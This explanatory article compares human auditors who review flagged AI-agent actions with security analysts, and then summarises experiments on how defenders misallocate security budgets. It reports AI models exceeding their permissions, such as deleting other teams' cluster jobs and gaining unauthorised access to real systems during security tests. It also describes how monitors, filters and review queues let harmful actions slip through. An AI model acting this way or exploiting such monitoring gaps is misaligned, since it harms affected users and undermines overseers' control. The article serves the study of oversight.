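# Predictable human biases in security defenders and what AI monitoring must compensate for

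## What does a person who reviews flagged AI actions have to do?

Computer security depends on defenders, the people who decide where effort goes and whether a warning is real. Researchers have found that defenders predictably spread budgets too evenly, misjudge rare events, and pay less attention to warnings after a long run of false ones. An organisation can therefore design its procedures to account for these errors.

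AI developers use AI models that write code, run commands and change files with little supervision. A monitor, an automated system that is often itself an AI model, scores these actions for danger and flags some of them, which means sending them to a person for review. Developers now rely on this person, called an auditor, to decide whether each flagged action is harmful. Among security defenders, the analysts who investigate alerts from security tools in a company's security operations centre have the most similar working conditions. Almost everything an auditor reads is harmless, which causes most of the job's difficulty.

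### One action, from the agent to the auditor

An AI agent is a language model plus software, called the harness, that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The record of a whole run is called a trajectory, and it usually contains many actions.

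Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear failed jobs from a cluster of computers that several teams share. The agent writes a deletion command whose search pattern also matches other people's jobs, and the harness runs it. Later a monitor processes the trajectory, which consists of the request, the command and, if the developer supplies it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The monitor returns a score, say 70 out of 100, and raises a flag if the score reaches a decision threshold set by the developer. If the threshold is 60, the deletion joins a queue for human review, but if it is 80, the deletion goes unreviewed, as most actions do.

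The auditor who takes the case from the queue has to work out what the engineer wanted, what the agent had permission to touch, what the command did, and whether the agent reported the error. The auditor can't judge the case from the command alone, because the same command would have been correct if every job had belonged to the engineer. After checking these things, the auditor dismisses the case or escalates it.

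According to the *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff post an escalated problem on an internal channel and weigh how much effort it deserves. They may reverse the action, look for others like it, put in a quick fix, or change how the company trains later models. They are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. The company had not measured how well its investigations catch a misbehaving model.

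The cluster example resembles two real incidents reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the update assesses, inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor detected both, but a second automated filter kept them from reaching a researcher through the monitoring system. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, but the company also wanted to know about deletions that clearly went against users' intentions. An auditor can review a harmful action only if every earlier stage treats it as harmful.

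### Approving an action and reviewing it afterwards

An auditor who reads the trajectory the next morning is too late to save the jobs. An approval checkpoint, where the harness holds an action until a person approves it, can prevent irreparable damage. But it also makes the agent wait, which removes much of the reason for using one, and the number of requests can exceed what the available people can handle. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems. Reviewing actions afterwards lets the agent work at full speed and shows the auditor how the episode ended, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, its value lies in threats from which the company can recover.

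In everyday use, the person who approves an AI's actions is the user, who reviews them very differently from a dedicated auditor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers how its employees use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent usually needs a user's approval to run commands that are not on that user's permitted list. Anthropic considers this check weak, probably because the overwhelming majority of these reviews find nothing malicious and users stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. These users work at an AI developer, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

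A user who answers approval prompts has the advantage of knowing what they asked for, but they want the task finished, see one command at a time, and have to interrupt something else for every prompt. An auditor reads trajectories as a job and has no stake in whether the task gets done, but has to infer from the record what the user wanted. Poor results from approval prompts therefore suggest that auditors may also do badly, but auditors' performance has to be measured separately.

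Some systems block an action automatically and then immediately bring in a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, monitors the test environment in real time. If it detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape that environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and notifies a person. The block doesn't depend on how quickly the person responds, but a false alarm ends a run as well as taking up someone's time.

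### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A monitor scores a hit when it flags a harmful action, a miss when it fails to flag one, and a false alarm when it flags a harmless action. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Developers like to quote hit rates, but an auditor opening a case needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. This is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

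Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are truly harmful. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

If 10 out of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% hit rate catches 9 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions. The auditors therefore receive about 10,009 flags, of which 9 are for harmful actions, so the precision is about 0.09%. They will read about 1,100 harmless cases for every harmful one, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless actions and 90% of harmful ones.

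The next table keeps the 10 harmful actions and the 9 hits, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful actions in the queue | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

A better hit rate would barely change the queue. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions and kept the 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 0.1%, because nearly all the actions are harmless and 1% of those would still be flagged.

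The developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then some harmful actions also go unflagged. Changing the monitor can involve a similar tradeoff. When Anthropic switched from a version that gave its verdict directly to one that wrote out its reasoning first, the share of artificial dangerous transcripts it caught rose from 92% to 100%. The share of ordinary internal traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%, which gave reviewers more to check. The change of monitor may not explain that whole increase, because the traffic came from different stages of the model's internal use.

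Auditors have hit rates, false-alarm rates and thresholds too. An auditor's threshold is how suspicious they must be before they escalate. An auditor who misses many harmful cases may be unable to tell them from harmless ones, or may tell them apart quite well but demand too much proof before escalating. Better information would help with the first problem, and different instructions might be enough to fix the second.

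In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were checking training environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for flaws such as opportunities to cheat. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and problems arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic reports that some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how many mistakes reviewers made. Its remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, which in effect lowers the reviewers' threshold for escalation. These reviewers were judging environments rather than single actions, but the decision was much the same.

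### How much reaches a person

The 10,000 flags in the worked example are close to a real weekly volume. In February 2026, Anthropic was running a monitor on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. The monitor produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 20 people working full-time. Instead, a second model removed common types of false positive, and a third summarized the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 positives. Most positives in a system like this are not flags in the strict sense, because no person receives them.

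In the same report, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial trajectories containing subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% of those in two smaller sets. Anthropic had not tested the filter behind it. Neither monitors nor employees found any action in real use that would significantly contribute to the severe harms on the company's list, which is moderately reassuring. However, a researcher's reading list would look much the same in a week without harmful actions as in a week when the filter had discarded them.

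By April, researchers were reviewing more trajectories, around 50 a week. Anthropic was running two monitors, each flagging about 1% of the internal traffic it covered, and a filter discarded 95% of one monitor's positives. To test the filter, the company inserted five transcripts of staged harmful behaviour into a day's traffic, and the filter let four through.

Five cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they can illustrate how a filter would change the worked example. If it discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps four-fifths of the hits, about 500 false alarms and 7 harmful actions remain. Precision rises from 0.09% to 1.4%, and the auditors have far fewer actions to review, but the combined hit rate drops from 90% to 72%. If the auditors then recognise 80% of the harmful actions they review, the whole process catches about 58% of all harmful actions, assuming they read all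 500 or so flagged actions.

It also assumes that the monitor covers everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security practitioner's post on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) about the company's later report, says that about 50 trajectories a week still go to manual review. Coverage ranged from every relevant output of the most common agent set-ups to a fraction of 1% of other traffic. One unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the post points out that the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

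OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over roughly five months, about 1,000 of which led to flags of moderate severity. Its monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, received the full record of what each agent saw and did, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. A thousand flags in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so trajectories at Anthropic. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, and the similarity may be chance, but it would also be expected if the amount people review depends more on available staff time than on the amount of danger.

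Real base rates can be much lower than 10 in a million. After the unauthorised access during security tests came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search confirmed four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. That is one incident in 120 million transcripts, or one in 2.3 million of those selected. A person spending one minute on each selected transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

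### Security analysts as the nearest comparison

Research on auditors has only just begun, but security analysts have worked under comparable conditions for decades. Both review a queue that software fills, in which most entries are false alarms and real attacks are rare, and both must dismiss or escalate entries under time pressure. Findings that depend on the make-up of the queue, such as the decline in attention after many false alarms, are the most likely to apply to auditors.

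Findings about outguessing an opponent apply less well to auditors. An analyst is usually looking for a human intruder, while an auditor is reviewing the organisation's own tool, which mostly does what people ask and may cause harm through a careless search pattern with no hostile purpose. Anthropic attributes its security-test incidents partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. A model's habits can also change with the next version, so an auditor's experience may soon be out of date. However, a developer can rerun its model under altered conditions to find out why it acted as it did, which an analyst cannot do with a human intruder.

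Auditors, like security analysts, may wait a long time to find out whether a decision was right. For analysts, stolen data or a ransom demand sometimes reveals the answer, but a wrongly dismissed model action may leave no victim who complains. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's search dated from January 2026, and the company identified it only in August. An auditor who hears of a mistake seven months later, or never, has little chance of learning from it.

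An auditor may have more context than an analyst, who often works from fragments such as a log entry, a network address or a file name. The auditor may have the entire trajectory, with the model's written reasoning alongside each action. But a trajectory can be very long, the agent under review wrote much of it, and the auditor may start with a summary by another model. Each of these encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's verdict without checking it enough.

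## How do people divide a fixed security budget?

Before an auditor reads any flag, someone has to decide which systems to monitor closely and how much staff time to give each one. Defenders of ordinary networks make a similar choice when they divide a security budget among many weak points. Their choices are hard to study because companies keep security spending confidential and outsiders can rarely tell how much a given expense lowers the chance of a breach. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a laboratory experiment on small artificial networks, for which they could calculate the best allocation. Most participants spread their budgets too thinly, and probability weighting explains only part of this.

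### The edge that every attack shares

An attack graph is a map of the routes an intruder can take through a network. Each node is something the intruder can take over, such as a supplier's login or a control unit, and each edge is a step from one node to the next. The intruder starts at an entry node and tries to reach a critical node, the asset the defender must protect. Spending on an edge raises the chance of stopping an attack at that step.

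The most important graph in this research has five edges. Two branches, each two edges long, lead from the entry node to the same intermediate node, and a single edge leads from there to the critical node. An attacker can choose either branch but must cross the last edge.

In the version that Woods and colleagues call the Red network, *x* units of budget on an edge stop an attack there with probability

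*p* = 1 − exp(−*x*/18.2).

One unit on an edge stops about 5% of attacks, and the whole budget of 24 units stops 73%. An attacker gets past an edge with *x* units with probability exp(−*x*/18.2). The probability of getting past three edges in a row is the product of three such terms, exp(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/18.2), so it depends only on the total number of units along the path.

A unit on the shared edge raises the total of both paths. If the defender puts a unit on one branch instead, an attacker who can see the allocation will take the other path, so the defender gains nothing without adding a second unit there. Since protecting the branches takes twice as many units for the same gain, the best plan is to put all 24 units on the shared edge.

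In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for a defender with one critical asset. If protection follows this kind of exponential formula and all paths start out equally vulnerable, the defender can't do better than dividing the budget equally over a min-cut. A min-cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal would block every route to the target.

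An attacker has to get past every edge on an attack path, so stopping them at any one edge is enough. The chain from monitor to auditor, however, fails if any one stage misses the harmful action. The reasoning about shared edges therefore applies better to safeguards that work independently, such as a permission check that every agent must pass, than to this chain.

### What probability weighting does to the allocation

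Probability weighting means acting as if small probabilities were larger, and large ones smaller, than they are. Economists often describe it with a formula that Drazen Prelec published in 1998:

*w*(*p*) = exp[−(−ln *p*)^*a*].

Here *p* is the true probability, *w*(*p*) is the weight a person gives it, and *a* is a number above 0 and up to 1. A person with *a* = 1 weights every probability correctly, and smaller values mean more distortion. With *a* = 0.5, a 5% chance counts as 18% and a 73% chance counts as 57%. A probability of about 37% stays the same for every value of *a*. Researchers disagree about whether people treat rare attacks this way, and a later section covers that dispute.

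Suppose a defender with *a* = 0.5 has put all 24 units of the Red network on the shared edge, and considers moving four of them, one to each branch edge. Each path would lose four units and gain two, so the true chance of stopping an attack would fall from 73% to 70%. But the defender judges each edge separately. On the shared edge, the chance of stopping the attack would fall from 73% to 67%, which the defender perceives as a fall from 57% to 53%. On each branch edge, it would rise from zero to 5%, which the defender perceives as 18%. Since the attacker has to cross two branch edges as well as the shared one, the defender thinks the move would raise the overall chance of stopping an attack from 57% to 68%.

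The next table applies the same calculation to four allocations. The third is the best one from this defender's point of view.

| Allocation in the Red network | True chance of stopping an attack | Chance as judged with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 on the shared edge | 73% | 57% |
| 20 on the shared edge, 1 on each branch edge | 70% | 68% |
| 17.4 on the shared edge, 1.7 on each branch edge | 68% | 69% |
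| 4.8 on every edge | 55% | 65% |

To this defender even the equal split looks better than the correct answer, although it lets through 45% of attacks instead of 27%.

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues show why this happens at any value of *a* below 1. They add a second shared edge at the start of the graph and use a simpler formula, in which an attack gets past an edge with probability exp(−*x*). A biased defender perceives that probability as exp(−*x*^*a*). Because the curve *x*^*a* is infinitely steep at zero, spending a small amount on an unprotected edge always seems worthwhile. The defender therefore gives each branch edge 2^(1/(*a*−1)) times as much as a shared edge. With *a* = 0.5 that factor is a quarter, so each of the two shared edges gets a third of the budget and each of the four branch edges gets a twelfth. Any one path then holds only five-sixths of the budget, and the other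 sixth is wasted. As *a* approaches 1, branch spending approaches zero.

This version distorts the chance that an attack succeeds, whereas the version by Woods and colleagues distorts the chance that the defender stops it, which fits the standard theories better. Their version has no simple exact solution, but numerical calculations gave the same direction of error.

Both versions assume that people weight each edge first and combine the results afterwards. Since *w*(*p*) always rises with *p*, someone who first worked out the overall chance of stopping an attack under each allocation would rank the allocations correctly, however distorted their sense of each number. If probability weighting is the cause, software that displays that overall chance should remove the error. Woods and colleagues gave participants a table of probabilities for single edges, so their experiment doesn't test this.

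Probability weighting can also make defenders concentrate their budget instead of spreading it. *Effects of Behavioral Decision-Making in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Security Resource Allocation* (Abdallah, 2022) simulated a defender of four unconnected assets worth 1,000, 200, 40 and 8. Stronger weighting made the defender spend more on the most valuable asset and neglect the others, and an unbiased attacker exploited that neglect. The expected loss rose from about 27 with accurate probabilities to about 100 with strong weighting (*a* = 0.2). The right correction depends on how the assets connect, so an organisation can't correct for the bias by always telling people to concentrate their spending more.

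### The experiment

Woods and colleagues recruited 91 students at Purdue University and analysed 87, excluding four whose decision times the software failed to record. Each student received 24 defence units per round and could not save any for later. They played ten rounds in a row on each of five networks, in a random order for each student. A computer attacker saw each allocation and took the path where it was least likely to be stopped. Few real attackers know that much, but security researchers often plan for the worst case. This design also meant that students did not have to guess what the attacker would do.

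Students earned about $4.30 for a successful defence in a round drawn for payment, and took home an average of $20.10 for about 45 minutes. They could ask for a pen and calculator, and they took a short paid quiz to check that they could read the probability table. The mistakes are therefore unlikely to come only from carelessness or hard arithmetic.

The Orange and Yellow networks use the same graph as Red but different formulas for protection. Each unit protects less in Orange than in Red. In Yellow, the first few units on any edge are so effective that even an unbiased defender should put some on the branches. The Blue network has two separate paths of two edges each, plus a link from the middle of one path to the middle of the other. The Green network has one path of five edges and one of two.

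| Network | Best allocation | Prediction for *a* = 0.5 | What students did on average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 24 on the shared edge | 17.4 on the shared edge | 26.4% put all 24 there |
| Orange | 24 on the shared edge | 14.9 on the shared edge | 16.1% put all 24 there |
| Yellow | 15.6 on the shared edge | 12.7 on the shared edge | 13.8% put all 24 there, which is too many |
| Blue | 0 on the link | 0 on the link | about a third put nothing there; 46.0% put more than 1 |
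| Green | 12 on each path | 4.8 on the long path | 19.5% split equally; 25.3% put less on the long path; the rest put more |

Most students made some error. In Red, Orange and Yellow, about 40% gave the shared edge less of the budget than even very strong probability weighting would explain.

The Blue network gives clearer evidence of another cause. An attacker who uses the link must also cross the first edge of one path and the last edge of the other. Putting six units on each of the four main edges makes all three routes equally strong. Moving a unit to the link strengthens the route through it but weakens the others, which the attacker then uses. This holds for every value of *a*, so a student who regularly defended the link must have had some other reason.

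### Spreading evenly, and stopping attacks early or late

Woods and colleagues had not planned to look for other biases. After the experiment, they clustered the students into ten groups by how similar their allocations were and looked at the most typical member of each group. Two groups, with about 17% of the students, behaved much as accurate defenders would. Three habits besides probability weighting could account for the rest.

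Naive diversification means spreading a budget evenly over the options regardless of what each one yields. The idea comes from research on retirement savings, where people offered *n* funds tend to put about 1/*n* of their money into each. Savers have some reason to hold different assets, since one may do badly while others do well. In the experiment, all the edges protected the same node, so spreading the budget did not reduce risk in this way.

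Naive diversification explains why students defended the useless link in Blue and why over half of them favoured Green's long path, which has more edges to fund. An even split over Green's seven edges puts about 17 units on the long path and 7 on the short one. The attacker takes the short path, and the defender stops about 31% of attacks, compared with 48% under the best allocation.

Some students preferred to stop attacks early and put most of their units near the entry node, while others preferred to stop them late and defended the edges next to the critical node. Woods and colleagues link these preferences to how people feel about waiting for news, since stopping an attack early shortens the dread of its approach and stopping it late postpones possible bad news. But the students saw the result all at once, with no animation of the attacker's progress, so they had nothing to wait for,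 though they may have imagined the attack unfolding. A simpler explanation might be that some people think of security as protecting the perimeter and others as protecting the most valuable asset. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Early defence can work very badly. A student who put 12 units on each of the two entry edges in Red would stop only 48% of attacks, fewer than with an even split. Late defence happens to be right in Red because the shared edge comes last. Some students who seemed to solve the problem may therefore have just preferred the end of the path, and a few of them probably kept the same allocation in Yellow, where it was wrong.

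To check these explanations, Woods and colleagues measured each habit in some networks and used it to predict allocations in others. Students who put more on the useless link in Blue put less on the shared edge in Red, Orange and Yellow. Those who defended early in Blue and Green also put less on the shared edge. Both relationships held after the researchers controlled for students' subject, grades, decision time and measured probability weighting. The habits seem fairly stable within a person, at least over an hour in the same laboratory.

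Ten rounds of practice helped a little. Students moved towards the best allocation in Red, Orange and Blue, but showed no clear trend in Yellow or Green. They found out only whether the attack had succeeded, which is weak feedback because even the best allocation in Red fails 27% of the time, so a student could improve an allocation and still lose the next round.

### How much does probability weighting explain?

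To test the theory directly, Woods and colleagues needed a measure of *a* that didn't come from the defence task. They had the same students play the attacker and choose between two paths with known chances of success. In one example, the top path had two steps with chances of 42% and 41%, or about 17% overall. The bottom path had steps of 6% and 100%, or 6% overall. The top path is nearly three times as likely to succeed, but a person with *a* below about 0.6 would choose the bottom one, because 6% would feel much larger to them than it is. The software chose each question based on earlier answers. Students had no pen or calculator, so that they couldn't easily multiply the chances.

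By this measure, 20% of students had an *a* of at least 0.95, which is close to accurate, and 20% were below 0.64. About 60% were at 0.80 or above, where the weighting is mild enough to give them only a slight incentive to spread their units. At *a* = 0.8, moving four units off the shared edge in Red appears to raise the chance of stopping an attack from 67% to 68%, while at *a* = 0.5 it appears to raise it from 57% to 68%. Most students' measured distortion therefore seems too small to explain how widely they spread their units.

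Some results do support the theory. Students with a higher *a* put more on the shared edge in Red and Orange (correlations of 0.26 and 0.23). Those with an *a* of at least 0.9 also put less on the shared edge in Yellow than in Red or Orange, as an accurate defender should, but the others did not. With the controls for other habits, *a* still predicted allocations in Yellow and, at the lenient 10% significance level, in Orange, but no longer in Red.

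In the Green network, the results were the opposite of what was predicted. People with a low *a* should overvalue thin protection on the five edges of the long path, think that path is safer than it is, and shift units to the short one. Instead, students with a lower *a* put more on the long path, even after the researchers controlled for naive diversification. In the Blue network, where *a* should make no difference, students with a lower *a* wasted more on the link, but that relationship disappeared when the researchers added the controls.

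The measure of *a* is also doubtful. Woods and colleagues also estimated *a* from choices between ordinary lotteries, and the two estimates were not significantly correlated (0.17). The estimates should have agreed much better if *a* were a stable trait that shaped a person's choices in general. The estimate from the attack task was strongly correlated (0.76) with how consistently a student chose the better option in that task, so a low *a* may partly reflect random or confused answers.

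This would explain the odd result in Green. Students who found the tasks difficult would answer erratically as attackers, which lowers their estimated *a*, and as defenders would fall back on a simple rule such as an even split. They would then put too much on the long path and the useless link, as the students with low estimates did. Engineering students came closer to the best allocation in three of the five networks, which also suggests that mathematical skill matters. Woods and colleagues themselves say their measure may pick up only cognitive ability.

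A single allocation can't identify the cause either. A student who puts 16 units on the shared edge in Red and 2 on each of the others might have strong probability weighting, or weaker weighting combined with a taste for even splits. Stronger weighting partly offset by a preference for late defence would produce the same allocation. Most students underfunded the shared edge, and many spent units on protection that did nothing, but the evidence for any one cause is much weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. A manager who wants to prevent this could start by calculating where an extra unit of effort does the most good, which helps whatever the cause. Training people to judge small probabilities better is less certain to help, since it works only if misjudged probabilities are the problem. Dividing auditors' time calls for a similar calculation, described later.

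### A second sample from the same laboratory

*BASCPS* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020), by members of the same research group, reports an experiment with 145 students in the Purdue laboratory that Woods and colleagues used. Students again divided 24 units for ten rounds per network against a simulated attacker, but on only two networks, one with a shared edge at the end and one with a useless link. About 27% put everything on the shared edge, close to the 26.4% among the 87 earlier participants, and 29% put nothing on the useless link, close to the earlier figure of roughly one-third.

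The authors don't report whether any students belong to both samples. The pay differed, with the 145 receiving $5 for taking part and $7.50 for a successful defence in one randomly chosen round per network. That suggests separate sessions, but it is safer not to count the two samples as 236 different people. Even if nobody took part twice, both samples come from one university and one group of researchers, so the close match is weak evidence about other populations. All the participants were students, so these samples can't show whether security professionals do better.

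In the larger sample, students on average put somewhat more on the shared edge in later rounds, but only 32% improved, while 41% showed no learning and 27% got worse. Some gave the shared edge fewer than 5 of their 24 units, which is less than it would get from an even split, so neither probability weighting nor naive diversification can explain their choices. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues suspect that these students used some other rule of thumb, but couldn't identify it.

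They then used simulations to estimate the losses such biases could cause in larger systems. One modeled a solar generator and a vehicle-charging station, each with its own defender. When the researchers increased the number of links between the two halves from 2 to 12, total losses rose by 500% if both defenders judged probabilities correctly and by 1,230% if both had *a* = 0.6. The added links create more attack routes, and biased defenders waste money on more of them.

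Pooling budgets helped both accurate and biased defenders. When one defender held 20% of the money and the other 80%, letting each spend anywhere in the system cut total losses by 88.5% for accurate defenders and 81.2% for biased ones. In this model, where defenders are allowed to spend can matter more than how well they judge the odds. When the budgets were split 40:60 or more unequally, two biased defenders who cooperated did better than two accurate ones who each protected only their own half.

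The simulations also suggest that spreading can do more damage than probability weighting. Weighting alone raised losses to at most about 3.3 times the lowest achievable level in the solar and charging system, and 3.6 times in an industrial control system. Requiring a fixed minimum spend on every edge raised losses to as much as 8.3 times that level in the first system and 826 times in the second. The 826 figure depends on an extreme assumption about how much people insist on spreading, so it is a warning about possible losses, not an estimate of actual ones.

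### Does guidance improve people's allocations?

Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, base a decision aid called Morshed on evidence from the 145 students. Morshed is a set of algorithms that recommend how to divide a budget over an attack graph. For a single round, it calculates the allocation that an accurate defender would choose. For repeated rounds, it can also use a record of the attacker's earlier paths.

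Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues tested six models of real systems, including an online shop, an internet telephone network and a 300-node power grid. For the most biased defender they considered (*a* = 0.4), losses were 2.4 to 18.7 times as large as under Morshed's allocation. For a mixed group, half accurate and half biased, they were 1.3 to 5.9 times as large on average.

However, all of these gains come from simulation. No student in the experiment received advice from Morshed, and the comparison assumes that defenders follow recommendations exactly. It measures the loss caused by the assumed bias, which is the most that perfect advice could recover, but not how much of that loss people would actually recover.

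The claim that Morshed can train people out of their bias has the same weakness. In the simulation, a learning algorithm started as a biased defender with *a* = 0.2 and tried different levels of bias. It received a larger reward whenever its allocation lowered the true expected loss, which made it more likely to repeat that level. After 100 rounds it chose the accurate level more than 90% of the time, and by 500 rounds it almost always did in most of the systems. A real defender sees only whether a breach happened, not the true expected loss, and doesn't get hundreds of comparable rounds. With that poorer feedback and ten rounds, 27% of the students got worse.

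People may also reject good advice. Woods and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts relied on their own judgement instead of an algorithm's more accurate advice. To test whether a tool like Morshed helps, researchers would have to give its recommendations to one group of defenders but not another, and compare the groups' final allocations.

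## Do security professionals make the same mistakes?

Security professionals might do better than the students in the attack-graph experiments. Researchers have asked professionals to price gambles, choose between security measures, estimate the likelihood of attacks and spend an imaginary budget. Experience seems to help a little. Professionals priced risks slightly closer to the expected losses than students did, and they chose better when a question was about security incidents instead of money. But they were poor at combining probabilities, disagreed widely about identical threats, and did no better than other people in a budget game. None of these studies repeated the attack-graph task, so they can't show whether professionals would underfund the shared edge too.

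### Paying to avoid a loss

Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues compared 54 information security professionals with 58 university students in *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals* (2015). The professionals averaged about nine years' experience, and most had taken or were taking a distance-learning master's degree in the subject. Each participant stated the most they would pay to avoid each of 12 gambles in which they could only lose money.

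One gamble was a 5% chance of losing $50. Its expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions, was 5% of $50, or $2.50. A person who cared only about average losses would pay at most $2.50 to avoid it.

| Gamble | Expected loss | Professionals' average price | Students' average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing $50 | $2.50 | $7.59 | $7.72 |
| 15% chance of losing $50 | $7.50 | $9.81 | $11.28 |
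| 50% chance of losing $50 | $25.00 | $21.52 | $23.97 |

The professionals offered to pay three times the expected loss to avoid the 5% chance of a loss, which means they treated it as a 15% chance. They offered 14% less than the expected loss to avoid the 50% chance, treating it as 43%. Probability weighting predicts errors in these directions. But someone with little feel for the numbers who named a moderate price every time would produce much the same pattern.

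Paying more than the expected loss can be reasonable when it insures people against losses they couldn't bear. But few people need insurance against losing $50, and an organisation that paid three times the expected loss on each of hundreds of small risks would waste most of the money. The prices may also be exaggerated, because participants' earnings depended on a separate set of choices and a high price cost them nothing.

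The other gambles had the same expected losses but gave a range for the probability, the amount, or both. People who pay extra to avoid unclear odds show ambiguity aversion. When both were ranges, the professionals raised their average price by $0.93, $3.80 and $2.69 at the three levels of risk. The students added about $5 at the two lower levels but offered $2.22 less at the highest, so the professionals' aversion was more consistent than the students' but not stronger. The professionals' average price was closer to the expected loss than the students' in 11 of the 12 gambles, although the difference was only 13 cents for the plain 5% gamble.

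*Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision-making* (Mersinas, 2016) reports another error that experience didn't remove. Both professionals and students were inconsistent between choosing gambles and pricing them. Risk aversion can't explain this, because a cautious person should be cautious in both tasks.

### Halving a risk and removing it

Security measures rarely remove a risk entirely, so defenders need to judge how much a partial improvement is worth. Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, tested this judgment in 78 people from the same university's security courses, most of them working professionals. Participants stated how much they would pay to halve the probability of a loss, to halve its size, or to avoid it altogether.

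The amount of protection made little difference to what they would pay. When they faced a 5% chance of losing $50, they offered $8.77 on average to halve the probability, which lowers the expected loss by $1.25, and about $8.60 to eliminate the risk, which lowers it by $2.50. When the chance was 50%, they offered $11.73 to halve it, which is worth $12.50, and about $13 to eliminate it, which is worth $25.

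Mersinas and colleagues suggest that professionals may doubt any promise to remove a risk completely, or may see their job as reducing risks rather than passing them to an insurer. Such doubt would be sensible at work, where no product stops every attack. But the professionals also undervalued complete removal in the abstract gambles, where the rules guaranteed it, so doubt can explain only part of the result.

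Security knowledge did seem to affect the professionals' answers in one comparison. In scenarios about protecting an asset worth $75,000 from a 5% risk, they offered about $10,500 to halve the loss but only $7,800 to halve the probability, although both had the same expected value. They showed a similar preference at 15%, but no clear one at 50% or in the abstract gambles. This preference may not be a bias, because a measure that contains the damage may also help against attacks that nobody foresaw, and professionals may have applied that knowledge to scenarios that didn't mention such attacks.

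The way the researchers described the money also affected the prices. Participants randomly assigned a new $10 for each of three decisions offered more to eliminate the risk than those given $30 to cover all three. Participants who saw the same kind of decision as a chance to win money offered more still. A manager who budgets by project instead of for the whole department might therefore lead staff to spend more to eliminate risk, even if the threats stayed the same.

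### Prevention and detection

The professionals' preference for limiting losses seems to conflict with the common claim that defenders put too much into prevention. Evidence for that claim includes a Texas Tech University dissertation, *Investment decisions in acquiring information security measures*, which reports that people invested 30% to 60% more in preventing incidents than in detecting and responding to them, even though both gave the same return. They also overspent by about 13% of the asset's value, whether the risk was large or small. The findings describe a "typical decision maker", so they may not apply to trained security staff.

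Safi and Browne (2015) ran such an experiment as a pilot study at the same university, reported in *Investment in Information Security Measures*. They asked 21 business undergraduates to protect data worth $10,000. Every $1,000 spent on either prevention or detection halved the chance of losing the data. When students could buy both, they spent an average of $1,994 on prevention and $1,412 on detection, or 41% more on prevention. When they could buy only one type at a time, they spent about the same on each.

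The students also bought protection that cost more than it saved. For example, spending $1,000 to cut the chance of losing the data from 10% to 5% saves only $500 on average. When the best investment was zero, the students still invested 95% of the time, even though a calculator showed them the remaining risk and they could earn up to $20 for good decisions. Some may have felt that entering zero in a security experiment meant refusing to take part, which would make them look more wasteful than they are.

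Companies may show a similar preference for prevention. Safi and Browne cite an analysis of 20 years of data, presented at a conference held by the research firm Gartner, which found that companies had long spent too much on prevention technology and too little on detection and response. Some of this could be rational, because a customer or regulator may require particular preventive products, and detection has the continuing cost of paying someone to read the alerts. If AI developers share the preference, they will spend too little on monitors and auditors, but no experiment described here tests that.

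### Choosing between uncertain results

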